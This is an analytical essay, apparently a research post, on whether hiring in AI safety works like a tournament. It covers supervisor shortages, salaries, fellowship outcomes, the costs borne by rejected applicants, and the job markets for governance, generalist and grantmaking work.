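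In 2025, Kidd again argued for more founders, saying that too few people start organisations because founders get less status and pay than researchers. He acknowledged that he had less evidence than he would like, and that he had a conflict of interest because he runs a training organisation. One commenter replied that large employers could already take on plenty of people, and that rapid growth attracts applicants who learn how to pass the selection without being good at the work. The commenter thought the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse, while Kidd said MATS had raised its standard every time. MATS's own data support neither claim, since mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, though mentors may be judging each fellow against others they have recently met.

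*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds no solid evidence that founders are scarce, and suggests that there may be enough potential founders but too little support for them.

Some new organisations could make the shortage of supervisors worse. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that many recent hires at places like Redwood Research and METR would do more good by founding or joining organisations that bring people into the field. If they took this advice, research employers would lose some likely future supervisors while more juniors looked for work. This would ease the shortage only if the new organisations trained people until they could lead, or recruited people who already could.

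### When AI does the junior work

AI systems could ease this limit. A senior researcher can give experiments to AI agents instead of junior staff. A junior researcher with a good AI assistant may also need to ask the senior fewer questions, which would let each senior direct more people.

So far, employers in the field seem to expect a different result. They told MATS that experienced engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they could tell when the code was badly designed, while junior engineers often uncritically accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical work and more who could choose good questions and manage AI systems. These are forecasts, and Teichman told a reader who asked that MATS hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up.

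There is similar evidence from ordinary software companies. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that firms adopting an AI coding assistant hired fewer early-career workers from outside, while departures among existing staff did not increase. The effect on the whole market could be smaller if the people these firms didn't hire found jobs elsewhere, or larger if the firms took business from competitors. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cautions that it is still hard to show how much of the wider decline in junior hiring is due to AI.

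In an experiment described in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring another junior when the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context than when they were routine. The difference was 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The question was hypothetical, but the result suggests that a junior who can exercise judgement is harder to replace than one who mainly carries out instructions.

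Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, analyse how AI changes the bargain between trainee and employer. An apprentice who can't afford to pay for training does routine tasks for the employer in exchange for it. AI makes those tasks less valuable, but it may also make a fully trained person more productive. The outcome depends on the ratio of the value a trained person produces with AI to the value AI produces alone. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI may end it.

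In AI safety, the work of a researcher with excellent judgement may now be worth many times what an AI system can produce alone, which would make training researchers worthwhile. But most of this research has no market price, so the ratio is hard to estimate, and it will fall if AI's own ability to choose research questions improves faster than its ability to help people choose them.

An employer might also hire juniors but give them too little chance to learn. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm whose juniors become seniors by practising without AI on tasks where they can't trust AI's output. If juniors hand everything to AI, the firm produces no new seniors. Better AI also reduces the number of new seniors because it leaves fewer such tasks to practise on. The firm can protect its supply of seniors by giving juniors some difficult work to do unaided, but it has to accept worse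 results in the meantime.

In the supervision model, growth falls from 19% to 11% a year if AI halves the share of juniors who become seniors, or to 7% if employers instead take only one junior for each senior. Meanwhile, the field might be producing more research than ever, because AI agents would be helping its existing seniors. The shortage of new seniors would appear only some years later, and it would do little harm if AI could also supervise or lead research by then.

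### Applying this year

Suppose an organisation has five seniors who each supervise three juniors at a time, and each junior stays four years. It then has 15 junior places, and about four open each year. If twice as many good juniors applied, it would still hire about four. If the organisation grew by 19% a year, it would add roughly one senior, and so three junior places, by the following year.

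For a junior applicant who needs supervision, a limited supply of supervisors works much like a fixed number of posts. The number of places depends on whom the organisation hired and trained years earlier, and the organisation has to choose the best of this year's applicants to fill them. Within a single year, this meets the first two conditions for a tournament, even though the underlying problem is a shortage of supervisors.

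Someone who can work independently doesn't need one of the 15 places. The organisation can hire as many of these people as it can afford, and each one who can also supervise may open three more places for juniors. The same employer can therefore run a tournament for junior posts while applying a hiring bar to senior posts and leaving some of the senior posts empty.

A rejected junior can avoid the first contest by gaining experience somewhere else. Kidd recommends that many people who want to enter AI safety stay in academia and finish a PhD, because fellows who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better on average. Those who follow this advice will get much of their supervision from professors, who have good reason to take them on.

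## Pay, security and the position of those not hired

A junior applicant to an AI safety organisation may well be in a tournament in any given year, but losing it need not be a disaster. The damage depends on how much better off those hired are than those rejected, what applicants give up before they know the result, and how much of their preparation they can use elsewhere.

### What the winners earn

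Job adverts are the best public evidence on pay, though they give wide ranges and leave out the value of equity. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* offers $295,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, a more senior post, goes up to $555,000. A job board listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) at $350,000 to $500,000 in March, while an earlier version of the same advert on Anthropic's site gave $315,000 to $340,000.

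Nonprofits don't necessarily pay less than companies. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000, and on its *Careers* page METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. Government pays much less. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* offers £85,000 to £135,000 in London. ZipRecruiter lists a job running workshops for student AI safety groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at $100,000 to $150,000, though job boards are a weak source for pay.

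The academic figures come from *Faculty Salaries*, the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey of computing departments, and from NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (2026), which sets the pay of trainees on one kind of federal award.

| Position | Yearly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PhD student on an NIH award | $29,364 | NIH |
| New postdoc on an NIH award | $63,480 | NIH |
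| Newly hired assistant professor of computing | $128,000 (median, nine months) | CRA |
| Full professor of computing | $203,943 (median, nine months) | CRA |
| Research scientist, UK AI Security Institute | £85,000–£135,000 | AI Security Institute |
| Evaluation staff, METR | $286,000–$503,000 | METR |
| Alignment researcher, OpenAI | $295,000–$500,000 plus equity | OpenAI |
| Alignment researcher or engineer, Anthropic | $350,000–$500,000 | Anthropic |

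Many professors add summer pay from grants. Three more months at the same rate would bring the new assistant professor to about $171,000, still far below the bottom of OpenAI's range. Computing professors also earn more than those in most other subjects. Across all fields and ranks, American faculty earned an average of $105,657 in 2024–25, according to the National Education Association's *Faculty Pay After the Pandemic* (2026).

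The prize gap depends on what losers earn as well as on these salaries. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role offers $380,000 to $500,000 and doesn't require safety experience. Someone good enough for that job could probably get a similar one making AI models more capable, perhaps for similar pay. If OpenAI turned them down, they would miss the chance to work on safety but lose little money.

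A recent graduate whose best alternative pays $100,000 would earn at least $195,000 a year more in the OpenAI alignment post. That is a very large prize, but such a graduate is also less likely to win it.

A computer scientist who doesn't get a faculty job may earn more at a company than the person who was hired earns at the university. But a biologist who remains a postdoc earns about half as much as a new professor of computing.

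### Tenure against a high salary

Safety jobs at companies offer nothing like tenure. The OpenAI alignment advert describes the job as at-will, which means either side can end it at almost any time. The company also reserves the right to change base pay because of individual performance, company results or market conditions.

Over a career, the higher salary can make up for a lot of insecurity. Take a professor who averages $175,000 a year for thirty years, or $5.25 million in total. A company researcher earns $400,000 until the job ends, then $150,000 a year elsewhere for the rest of the thirty years. The researcher would match the professor's total if the company job lasted only three years. If the later work paid $100,000, it would have to last seven and a half. (This ignores tax, pay rises and equity.)

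The calculation treats all work as equally good, but many people enter AI safety because they care about the problem. A tenured professor can usually keep working on it for decades, while a company researcher may have to work on something else after a reorganisation, even if they remain well paid.

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, is a recent but disputed example. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team in July and moved senior staff to other teams, where they would work on areas such as cyber and biological threats. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the change as part of a wider restructuring.

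An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded its AI risk team, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety.

The disagreement may be partly about what counts as disbanding a team. According to the newspaper, the senior staff kept their jobs but the central team disappeared. Even that would be unusual for tenured professors, who could normally continue their own research if their department closed or merged. ETV Bharat also reports that some OpenAI employees saw the company's repeated reorganisations as a sign of instability.

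Jobs outside the companies aren't clearly more secure, since they depend on donors or political support. AI safety therefore offers larger but less lasting financial prizes than the faculty market.

### A well-paid tier inside a growing field

High pay at the top can create a tournament even when the field has a job for everyone. If a field has 100 people and 100 posts, of which 20 pay $400,000 and 80 pay $120,000, all 100 people may want the 20 better-paid posts.

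If the field then adds 50 people and 50 posts at the lower salary, it still has no shortage of jobs, but the share of people who can have one of the best-paid posts falls from 20% to 13%. The newcomers also compete for the best-paid posts with people who already have lower-paid AI safety jobs and so have more relevant experience.

This matters for AI safety because headcount rules, rather than a lack of supervisors, limit hiring at some larger organisations. If those organisations also pay the most, the number of best-paid jobs may stay fixed for a year while philanthropic money creates jobs elsewhere. A rejected applicant could then be likely to enter the field but unlikely to get one of its best-paid jobs.

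The high salaries alone are not evidence of a tournament. AI companies compete with other technology companies for the same researchers, and an employer with a hiring bar would also have to match those companies' offers.

Nonprofits can narrow the gap by raising their own pay, as METR seems to have done. In *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR advertises a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and says it may pay exceptional researchers much more. But raising pay can also replace many modest prizes with a few large ones, because a grant of $2 million a year covers 16 salaries at $125,000 but only five at $400,000.

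Hiring the five may still be a good use of the money. If one of them can direct several junior researchers and none of the 16 can, the more expensive team may eventually have room for more people. In the short term, though, there are fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

### Filling posts from inside

Companies can also fill safety posts with existing staff. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during an earlier company-wide push, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

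For comparison, the rough estimate for the whole AI safety field was 385 openings a year. The two numbers measure different things, because much of the engineers' work would not count as AI safety research and the moves were temporary. But they show that a large company can staff urgent work quickly without advertising any posts.

An existing employee has several advantages over an equally able outsider. Managers have already seen the employee's work, which matters a lot to safety employers who fear a bad hire. The employee also knows the company's systems, can start within days and may already have access to confidential models. The outsider would need interviews, time to learn the systems and perhaps a visa.

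Internal moves don't necessarily reduce the total number of jobs. If an engineer permanently leaves a product team, the company may recruit a replacement, and outsiders can apply. But that job requires product engineering skills rather than knowledge of AI safety. An applicant who has prepared only for safety jobs could find that the easiest job to get at an AI company is in a different department, and that taking it means spending some time on work they don't support.

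Companies can also use fellowships to decide who gets a job before advertising it. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows in past rounds went on to work there full time on AI safety. If nearly all of the 200 have finished, that is about 70 people.

The fellowship admits people with no earlier connection to Anthropic, so it is fairer to outsiders than a purely internal transfer. But it moves the main contest earlier, to the selection of fellows. Someone who isn't chosen may later compete with a former fellow whom the company has observed for four months.

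### The cost of trying

A future professor bears most of the cost before first applying for a faculty job. NIH awards support most PhD students for up to five years and postdocs for up to three. Someone who used all eight years at current rates would receive about $339,000, which is about $461,000 less than they would earn over the same period in a job paying $100,000 a year. The difference would be larger for a biologist who takes longer and smaller for someone whose alternative job pays less.

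A fellowship costs far less. MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for its 12-week summer 2026 programme, along with housing, meals and travel. The same $100,000 job would pay about $23,000 over that period, so the fellow gives up at most about $8,000, and perhaps nothing once the free housing and meals are included. About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, which delays their search for a permanent job but gives them an income in the meantime.

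Anthropic's fellowship may pay more than the job a fellow left. The advertised stipend for its 2026 rounds is $3,850 a week for four months, or about $67,000 in total, which is more than a new postdoc on an NIH award receives in a year. Anthropic warns that it doesn't guarantee fellows a job afterwards.

The larger costs fall on people who haven't won a paid place. Some programmes pay nothing, and others admit only people who have already done some research. A career-changer might leave a job paying $100,000 a year, study for six months, complete a fellowship and then spend another six months looking for work. That person would lose about $100,000 in salary, nearly all of it during the study and the job search. Someone who kept the job and studied in the evenings would lose much less money but might take longer to become competitive.

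There seems to be no survey of how many people leave a job to prepare for AI safety work, or how long they spend studying. The time people spend on applications is also poorly recorded, but one applicant, who writes as yeedrag, noted the hours and results for seven programmes, most of them for 2026:

| Programme | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR, online and unpaid | 9 | Offer |
| MATS | 22 | Work test, but no offer |
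| CHAI, a summer internship | 3 | No answer at the time of writing |
| MARS, mostly online and unpaid | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| Astra | 15.5, plus the coding test already taken for MATS | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |

The total is 61 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. MATS took more than a third of that: four hours for the general application, 13 for applications to individual mentors, two for the coding test and three for a work test. MATS has since changed its process. Its estimate of one or two hours for autumn 2026 could be right for the form but leave out most of what a finalist has to do.

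This is one applicant, and probably not a typical one. They had already written a first-author research paper and got a perfect score on the coding test. People with three offers may also be more willing to publish their results than people with none.

The process took longer because yeedrag advanced past the initial application stage. If every programme had rejected yeedrag at that stage, the seven applications would have taken about 21 hours. An unsuccessful applicant therefore spends less time on each attempt but may need many more. Three rounds at 61 hours each would take about a month of full-time work, spread over a year or more.

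The experience also shows that chance can affect the outcome after an applicant has put in this effort. SPAR first rejected the applicant, apparently because of a misunderstanding about how its selection worked. Two mentors who had interviewed the applicant were surprised and got in touch, and SPAR then made an offer. A less persistent applicant, or one with less attentive mentors, might have taken the rejection as final.

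Employers can bear some of the cost. METR pays candidates for work tests and for in-person trials of about two days, subject to visa and other restrictions, and reimburses travel and lodging. Candidates still have to find the time, which is harder for those with a job or children.

People who follow Kidd's advice and complete a PhD first can give up as much as they would in academia. But a doctorate is not the only route. OpenAI's alignment advert asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience, while Anthropic requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and says that candidates don't need formal credentials. Those who complete a PhD and aren't hired keep whatever value the degree has outside AI safety.

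### What unsuccessful applicants keep

The tournament model's assumption that a loser's preparation is wasted doesn't hold for technical AI safety. The OpenAI adverts list skill in running experiments, building evaluations and optimising large machine-learning systems, which ordinary technology companies also pay for. Preparation can therefore raise applicants' chances of being hired, and also their income if they are not.

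Whether preparation is worthwhile depends partly on how much it raises earnings elsewhere. Suppose a period of study costs $10,000 and adds five percentage points to the chance of winning a prize worth $100,000. The expected gain from winning is only $5,000. But if the study also adds $8,000 to what the person can earn elsewhere, it pays for itself even though they will probably lose.

An unsuccessful applicant's prospects elsewhere still depend on what they studied. Many employers want people who can train neural networks. A policy specialist may learn to write clear briefings and understand legislation, which other policy employers also value, but fewer employers need detailed knowledge of rival plans for controlling advanced AI. Knowing the names and customs of the AI safety community may help in some interviews but has almost no value elsewhere. There seem to be no figures on what unsuccessful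 policy applicants go on to earn, so the size of their disadvantage is unknown.

People who complete a fellowship but don't get a permanent job are better off than those who never get a fellowship. They may have a reference from a well-known researcher and a paper to show other employers or a PhD programme. Anthropic says over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship. Rejected applicants have only what they learned while preparing, and perhaps a research proposal they can reuse.

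Technical applicants therefore seem to keep much more of their investment than the warning about academia suggests. This conclusion rests mainly on what employers ask for. Data on people who tried and failed would be better evidence, but nearly all the published outcomes are for people accepted by a programme.

### Where former fellows go

MATS says that about 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded an organisation in the field. It had trained 446 people when it published these figures. Even if the figures are accurate, they cover only people who had passed a demanding selection process, many of whom might have found AI safety jobs without MATS. They therefore don't measure how much the fellowship helped its fellows, or what happened to the applicants it rejected.

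In the third quarter of 2025, MATS also surveyed its former fellows and analysed 106 of the 123 replies. MATS warns that the survey was voluntary and that engaged, successful fellows were more likely to respond.

Differences in response rates can greatly distort a survey's results. Suppose that only 60% of the 446 fellows were working in the field, and that 36% of that group answered a survey, compared with 12% of the others. The survey would get about 118 replies, and 82% of them would come from people in the field, well above the true figure of 60%.

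The results also have problems besides who replied. Weighting the rounds in MATS's table by their size gives about 95% working at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a leading AI company. The 81% figure is hard to believe, since Clay's data suggest that most former fellows who stay in the field work for nonprofits. MATS's accompanying text gives a lower range of 50% to over 80% for AI safety organisations. About a third of the people in the table came from the eighth round, which appears to have taken place in summer 2025, so they had barely finished the programme or were still on an extension.

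Among respondents whose latest round was 8.1, 33% had published something since MATS, compared with 83% of those from the earlier round 6.1. A paper often takes more than a few months to write and publish, so the lower figure doesn't mean that recent fellows are worse.

Anthropic's hiring figures also vary by date and measure. The advert for rounds starting in May and July 2026 said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. A later advert gave a range of 25% to 50%, and the programme's main page now says that over 35% joined. Offers and hires are different measures, and the figures cover different groups of fellows. Anthropic planned the first round for only 10 to 15 people, so two more offers would have raised that round's percentage by 13 to 20 points.

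These rates are better evidence of access to one employer than of the benefits of fellowships in general. Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in a full-time job there, and its own researchers supervise them. It says that many other fellows went to work on safety elsewhere, but doesn't say how many or what the rest are doing.

### The missing study of rejected applicants

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows people rejected by AI safety fellowships or employers, so there is no way to know how many tried again and succeeded, returned to a good job or spent years on the edge of the field. These numbers can't be inferred from the success of former fellows or from the stories of rejected applicants who happen to write about their experience.

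A programme could do such a study fairly cheaply because it already has applicants' names, contact details and scores. MATS made no initial offer to 2,077 of its summer 2026 applicants. It could pick 300 of them at random and find out what they were doing after one, two and five years. If it traced them all, its estimate of the share working in AI safety would probably be within six percentage points of the true share.

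Besides whether people got into the field, the study should record their current pay and type of work, the hours and money they spent preparing, any months without income, and whether the skills they learned helped them get another job. It should also record their job and salary before they applied. Otherwise someone who had a well-paid job all along might be mistaken for evidence that preparing for AI safety leads to one.

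A random sample would show how rejected applicants fared, but not how much worse off rejection had made them. For that, the programme would have to compare people of similar ability. The obvious comparison is between the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list, but mentors preferred the first group and may have been right that it was stronger. The groups are also small. If about half of each group had the outcome being measured, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Combining three rounds of the same size would lower that threshold to about nine points.

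A fairer comparison would use a lottery. If a mentor considered four applicants equally good but had only two places, the programme could choose two at random and follow the careers of all four. Any later differences between the two pairs would be due to the place or to chance, not to the selectors' judgement. The programme would have to tell applicants about the lottery beforehand and get their permission to contact them later.

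If the applicants who lost the lottery had similar jobs and salaries two years later, the fifth condition for a harmful tournament would probably not hold, at least for near-misses. If many had gone a year without income and then returned to their old work at their old salary, the comparison with academia would look much stronger. The study would also have to cover policy and generalist applicants, because good results for people with machine-learning skills might not apply to them.

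Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey from the programme that turned them down. A separate research group could send it, pay people to respond and check the public career profiles of those who don't. It would also need to report how many people it couldn't trace, since those who have left the field may be the hardest to find.

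## How the answer differs between kinds of AI safety work

Most of the evidence so far concerns technical research, especially by junior researchers. AI safety organisations also hire senior researchers, policy specialists, generalists and grantmakers (who find and assess projects for funders), and universities employ some safety researchers. The table applies the five conditions to each kind of work, but only the first two determine whether hiring for that work is a tournament.

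| Kind of work | Places fixed beforehand | Rank decides | Large prize gap | Costly to try | Losers keep little | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior technical research | Yes, within a round or a year | Mostly | Often | Weeks, or months for career-changers | No | A fairly mild tournament each year | The data are good for one fellowship, but there is little on jobs and nothing on what rejected applicants go on to do. |
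| Senior technical research | Seldom, except under company headcount rules | Seldom | Small in pay | Years, but useful elsewhere | No | A hiring bar | Employers largely agree, but MATS collected most of their accounts. |
| University faculty posts | Yes | Yes | Depends on the subject | Years | Not in computer science | A tournament | The evidence on the faculty market is strong, but no figures separate out AI safety posts. |
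| Governance | Usually in government, less so elsewhere | Among eligible applicants | Unknown | Varies, and may include a degree or a move | Partly | Several markets, some of them short of candidates | It rests on a few adverts, some reporting on one EU office and programmes' own claims. |
| Generalist work | Probably not | Seldom | Unknown | Often months for outsiders | Partly | A hiring bar, where the job requires knowledge of the field | Nearly all of it comes from small interview studies and organisations that train generalists. |
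| Grantmaking | No | Seldom | Unknown | Little to apply, more to learn the field | Partly | A hiring bar, with too few managers for juniors | One large funder gives a detailed account, but others have published very little. |

### Research inside and outside universities

Junior technical research has many trained applicants but a limited number of supervisors in any one year. Topaz, agucova and Bates report in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. An employer with the money and a supervisor for a second post could therefore fill it immediately.

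When hiring senior researchers, the same employer may find nobody good enough. Some technical specialisms are also short of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' board required information security skills. Very few programmes train people for that work, so people who can protect a model from theft may face much less competition than people who study how it reasons.

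University posts in AI safety are part of the faculty market. A safety researcher who applies for a machine learning post in a computer science department may also compete with people who work on robotics or computer vision.

How much a candidate loses by not being hired depends on the discipline. Companies hire a much smaller share of new PhDs in the social sciences than in computer science, so a political scientist who studies AI treaties probably has worse alternatives than a computer scientist who tests models.

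Some university research on AI safety does not depend on new faculty posts, however. Tenured professors can take up the subject, and grants can pay for postdocs and research staff. Funders can therefore expand university research quite quickly, but the postdocs they pay for will later face the usual odds if they want to become professors.

### Governance is several job markets

AI governance is work on the rules that governments and companies set for AI, from drafting proposals to enforcing laws. Many of its jobs have requirements that split applicants into separate groups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that people working on American policy usually need to spend a lot of time in Washington, and people working on EU policy in Brussels. Some public posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree.

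The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes jobs that combine several of these requirements. The Commission expects to fill about 40 contract posts in 2027 to help enforce the EU's AI law. Applicants must be EU citizens, know one EU language thoroughly and another well enough for the job, and work in Brussels. A legal officer with a master's degree in law also needs at least two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on compliance work.

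Suppose 600 people around the world would like to be legal officers there. If a fifth are EU citizens, a third of those would move to Brussels, and a quarter of those willing to move have the right experience, only ten candidates are left. An American lawyer without EU citizenship isn't competing with them, even with an excellent record.

Washington has similar barriers. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship requires US citizenship, and several of its possible host offices also require a security clearance (Opportunity Desk, 2026). IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* is open to remote fellows in many countries, but its Washington track takes only people who already have the right to work in the United States. Horizon (2026) can't sponsor visas for its AI policy Career Accelerator.

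Even people who can legally work in several countries may not be equally useful in all of them. A reader of Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023) pointed out that the same person could be highly qualified to develop policy in Britain but highly underqualified to do so for the US or India.

There is very little public data on how many qualified people compete for these jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the available information on governance organisations' hiring needs as "close to zero". The fullest account it identifies is still Clarke's post, which rests on interviews with a few people who were hiring in 2023, before the EU AI Office existed. Those employers struggled to find people who could both judge whether a policy was a good idea and work out exactly what officials would have to do to implement it.

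The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, but still had no head for its safety unit. Recent adverts offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited months for a decision. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the total at 140 in 2026. The office had grown by at most 15 people, although it may have hired more and lost some.

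As at a university, a budget limits the number of posts. But an extra post on the same terms might have stayed empty too, so the office did not look like a tournament. Its difficulties also don't prove that Europe lacks suitable people, because better pay or a faster process might have attracted them. The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff by August 2025. It can pay more than usual civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

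Evidence from some fellowships suggests that good candidates are in demand. Horizon (2026) says that most of its fellows receive several offers from host organisations and that nearly all find a placement. But Horizon pays their salaries, so an offer doesn't show that the host has money for a permanent post. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027, but the exact number depends partly on the quality of the applicants, so it is not awarding a fixed number of prizes.

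People who get a governance job may also have to compete again fairly soon. The AI Office's contracts last one year at first and up to six years in total. GovAI (2026), a research organisation, hires research fellows for two years and may renew their contracts.

### Hundreds of applicants, few generalists

Some generalist posts are not especially hard to fill. AI safety employers can usually hire an accountant from outside the field, because the work is much the same in any organisation. The complaints mostly concern senior jobs, such as head of operations, and jobs such as running a fellowship, where the person has to judge which applicants and projects the field needs.

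Topaz and colleagues say that a non-research post may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who are competent, committed to the mission and familiar enough with AI safety. This could happen if, say, 400 people apply, one in ten has the right experience and one in ten knows the field well. If the two are unrelated, only about four applicants will have both. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that employers filling senior operations posts mostly find junior people who share the mission or experienced people who don't, so these posts may have even fewer suitable candidates.

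Few programmes give people both experience and knowledge of the field. Topaz and colleagues count about seven non-research fellowships and around 20 research fellowships, and estimate that existing routes into field-building lead to only 5 to 10 new generalist hires a year.

The number of places alone is weaker evidence that non-research work is neglected. Topaz and colleagues believe that a few hundred people do non-research work and a few thousand do research. With about 300 non-research fellows and 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, each group has very roughly one trainee per existing worker. McAleese counts far fewer researchers, which would mean more trainees per researcher and a larger imbalance. Topaz and colleagues also had a programme to promote, because their post announced the Generator Residency, which trains 15 to 30 generalists for three months.

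A 2026 study drew on eight exchanges with people at AI safety organisations. One person was interviewed twice, so there were at most seven participants. Most worked in governance or field-building, and few represented technical organisations.

The participants usually filled generalist posts through personal connections. Open hiring rounds often drew too few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field, so a vacancy doesn't always bring hundreds of applications. One small research organisation said it had solved its most recent operations problem with a referral and no longer considered generalist hiring one of its main challenges. A field-wide shortage may be hard to see from inside an organisation whose contacts can suggest candidates.

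The participants also disagreed about what to look for in candidates. Some put commitment to the mission first and were willing to teach the rest. Others put professional skill first, because they thought anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects had already shown some commitment. One employer could therefore hire an experienced manager from another industry whom another employer would reject.

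Several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One had seen a recruit with no experience in the field do so. If this is generally true, much of the shortage comes from employers rejecting people they could train quickly.

A reader who had run a small AI safety organisation thought that reaching a reasonable standard so quickly would take far more individual mentoring than anybody provides, and that a newcomer can easily mistake a short summary of the field's competing views for a real understanding of them. He also worried that a person hired for a narrow job might later move into one that required better strategic judgement.

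Another reader argued that the study should have compared AI safety with established industries and looked at what organisations spend on these roles, instead of asking employers about their problems. The same reader objected to the word "generalist", because operations and communications are specialisms too, and suggested that experienced people may stay away because a career funded by donations is risky. A third reader, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised to hear of a shortage because many of the bootcamp's participants were experienced generalists interested in AI safety.

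The two people who wrote the study were trying to move into generalist work themselves, and they acknowledged that this might incline them to see a gap. The most important disagreement is probably over how long it takes to learn the field. An employer could test this by hiring a few experienced outsiders and comparing their work after six months with that of people hired from within.

### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

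Grantmaking is the smallest of these markets. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grantmaking. The estimate comes from Julian Hazell, who used to make AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. He spent about 20 minutes on it and had little confidence in the result. Counting programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles would bring the total to perhaps 70 to 90.

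If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion in a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. Hazell says that a staff shortage led Coefficient Giving to reject some proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund and to leave others waiting too long.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, says the funder routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned. In May 2026 the funder extended a deadline because too few people had applied. Unfilled jobs are good evidence of a hiring bar, although the claim that jobs go unfilled comes from an advert and concerns only one funder.

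The blogger Scott Alexander asked in the comments why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives temporary grantmakers a month or two to investigate organisations and then distributes millions of dollars. If that works, he argued, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same.

The post's author replied that many of the funder's grantmaking jobs suit recent graduates, but that it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Much of the new work also consists of identifying what the field lacks and finding someone to found an organisation, which takes far longer than assessing applications. On this account, a shortage of supervisors limits junior hiring in grantmaking, as it does in research. The argument is less convincing for routine grants to established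 organisations, where temporary staff might help.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at the same funder, had earlier said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending, but also that he was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Hiring more people to read proposals would have achieved little if there weren't enough good proposals, so the case for hiring depends on whether grantmakers can get new projects started.

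### Why newcomers still choose research

Even if generalists and grantmakers are scarce, many would-be researchers don't switch to those roles, partly because of pay. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, most students who organise university AI safety groups still want to be researchers, although they already have some field-building experience. They often study computer science, and technical posts usually pay more.

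Research can also bring more status than running an organisation or making grants, because researchers have papers to show for their work, while almost nobody may know about a grantmaker's best decisions.

Training programmes add to the imbalance. Aspiring researchers can take an introductory course, learn technical skills at a bootcamp and then apply for a series of fellowships, each of which strengthens the next application, but there is no comparable route for generalists. Even people who would rather run an organisation have a reason to apply for research fellowships, because these also teach them about the field and introduce them to employers. Research fellowships therefore attract extra applicants who don't want research careers.

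Choosing research can be sensible for each person even if it leaves the field with the wrong mix of researchers and generalists. Suppose that, counting both pay and standing, a research job is worth $100,000 a year more to a student than their best alternative, and a generalist job is worth $50,000 more. If the student has a 15% chance of getting the research job, pursuing generalist work is the better choice only if the chance of getting a generalist job is above 30%. A shortage of experienced generalists doesn't give an inexperienced student that chance.

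The two conditions can last because higher pay for generalists would attract more applicants but can't quickly produce people with ten years of management experience. Some programmes are trying to change what people prepare for. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) is open to researchers who want to change direction. It lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the field's most sought-after people.

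### Who could move across

Some governance jobs need skills similar to those technical fellows learn. The European AI Office, for example, wants people who can evaluate models, test their safeguards or study their internal workings. A researcher rejected by a company could apply there without retraining, but would need to be an EU citizen willing to live in Brussels. Moving into legal or legislative work would take much longer.

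Junior researchers could also become grantmakers, particularly for technical projects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* quotes a grantmaker who thinks even junior colleagues can help develop Coefficient Giving's technical strategy. But understanding research is only part of the job. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts most weight on the ability to judge people and projects, and suggests that experience as a manager, recruiter or venture capitalist is useful.

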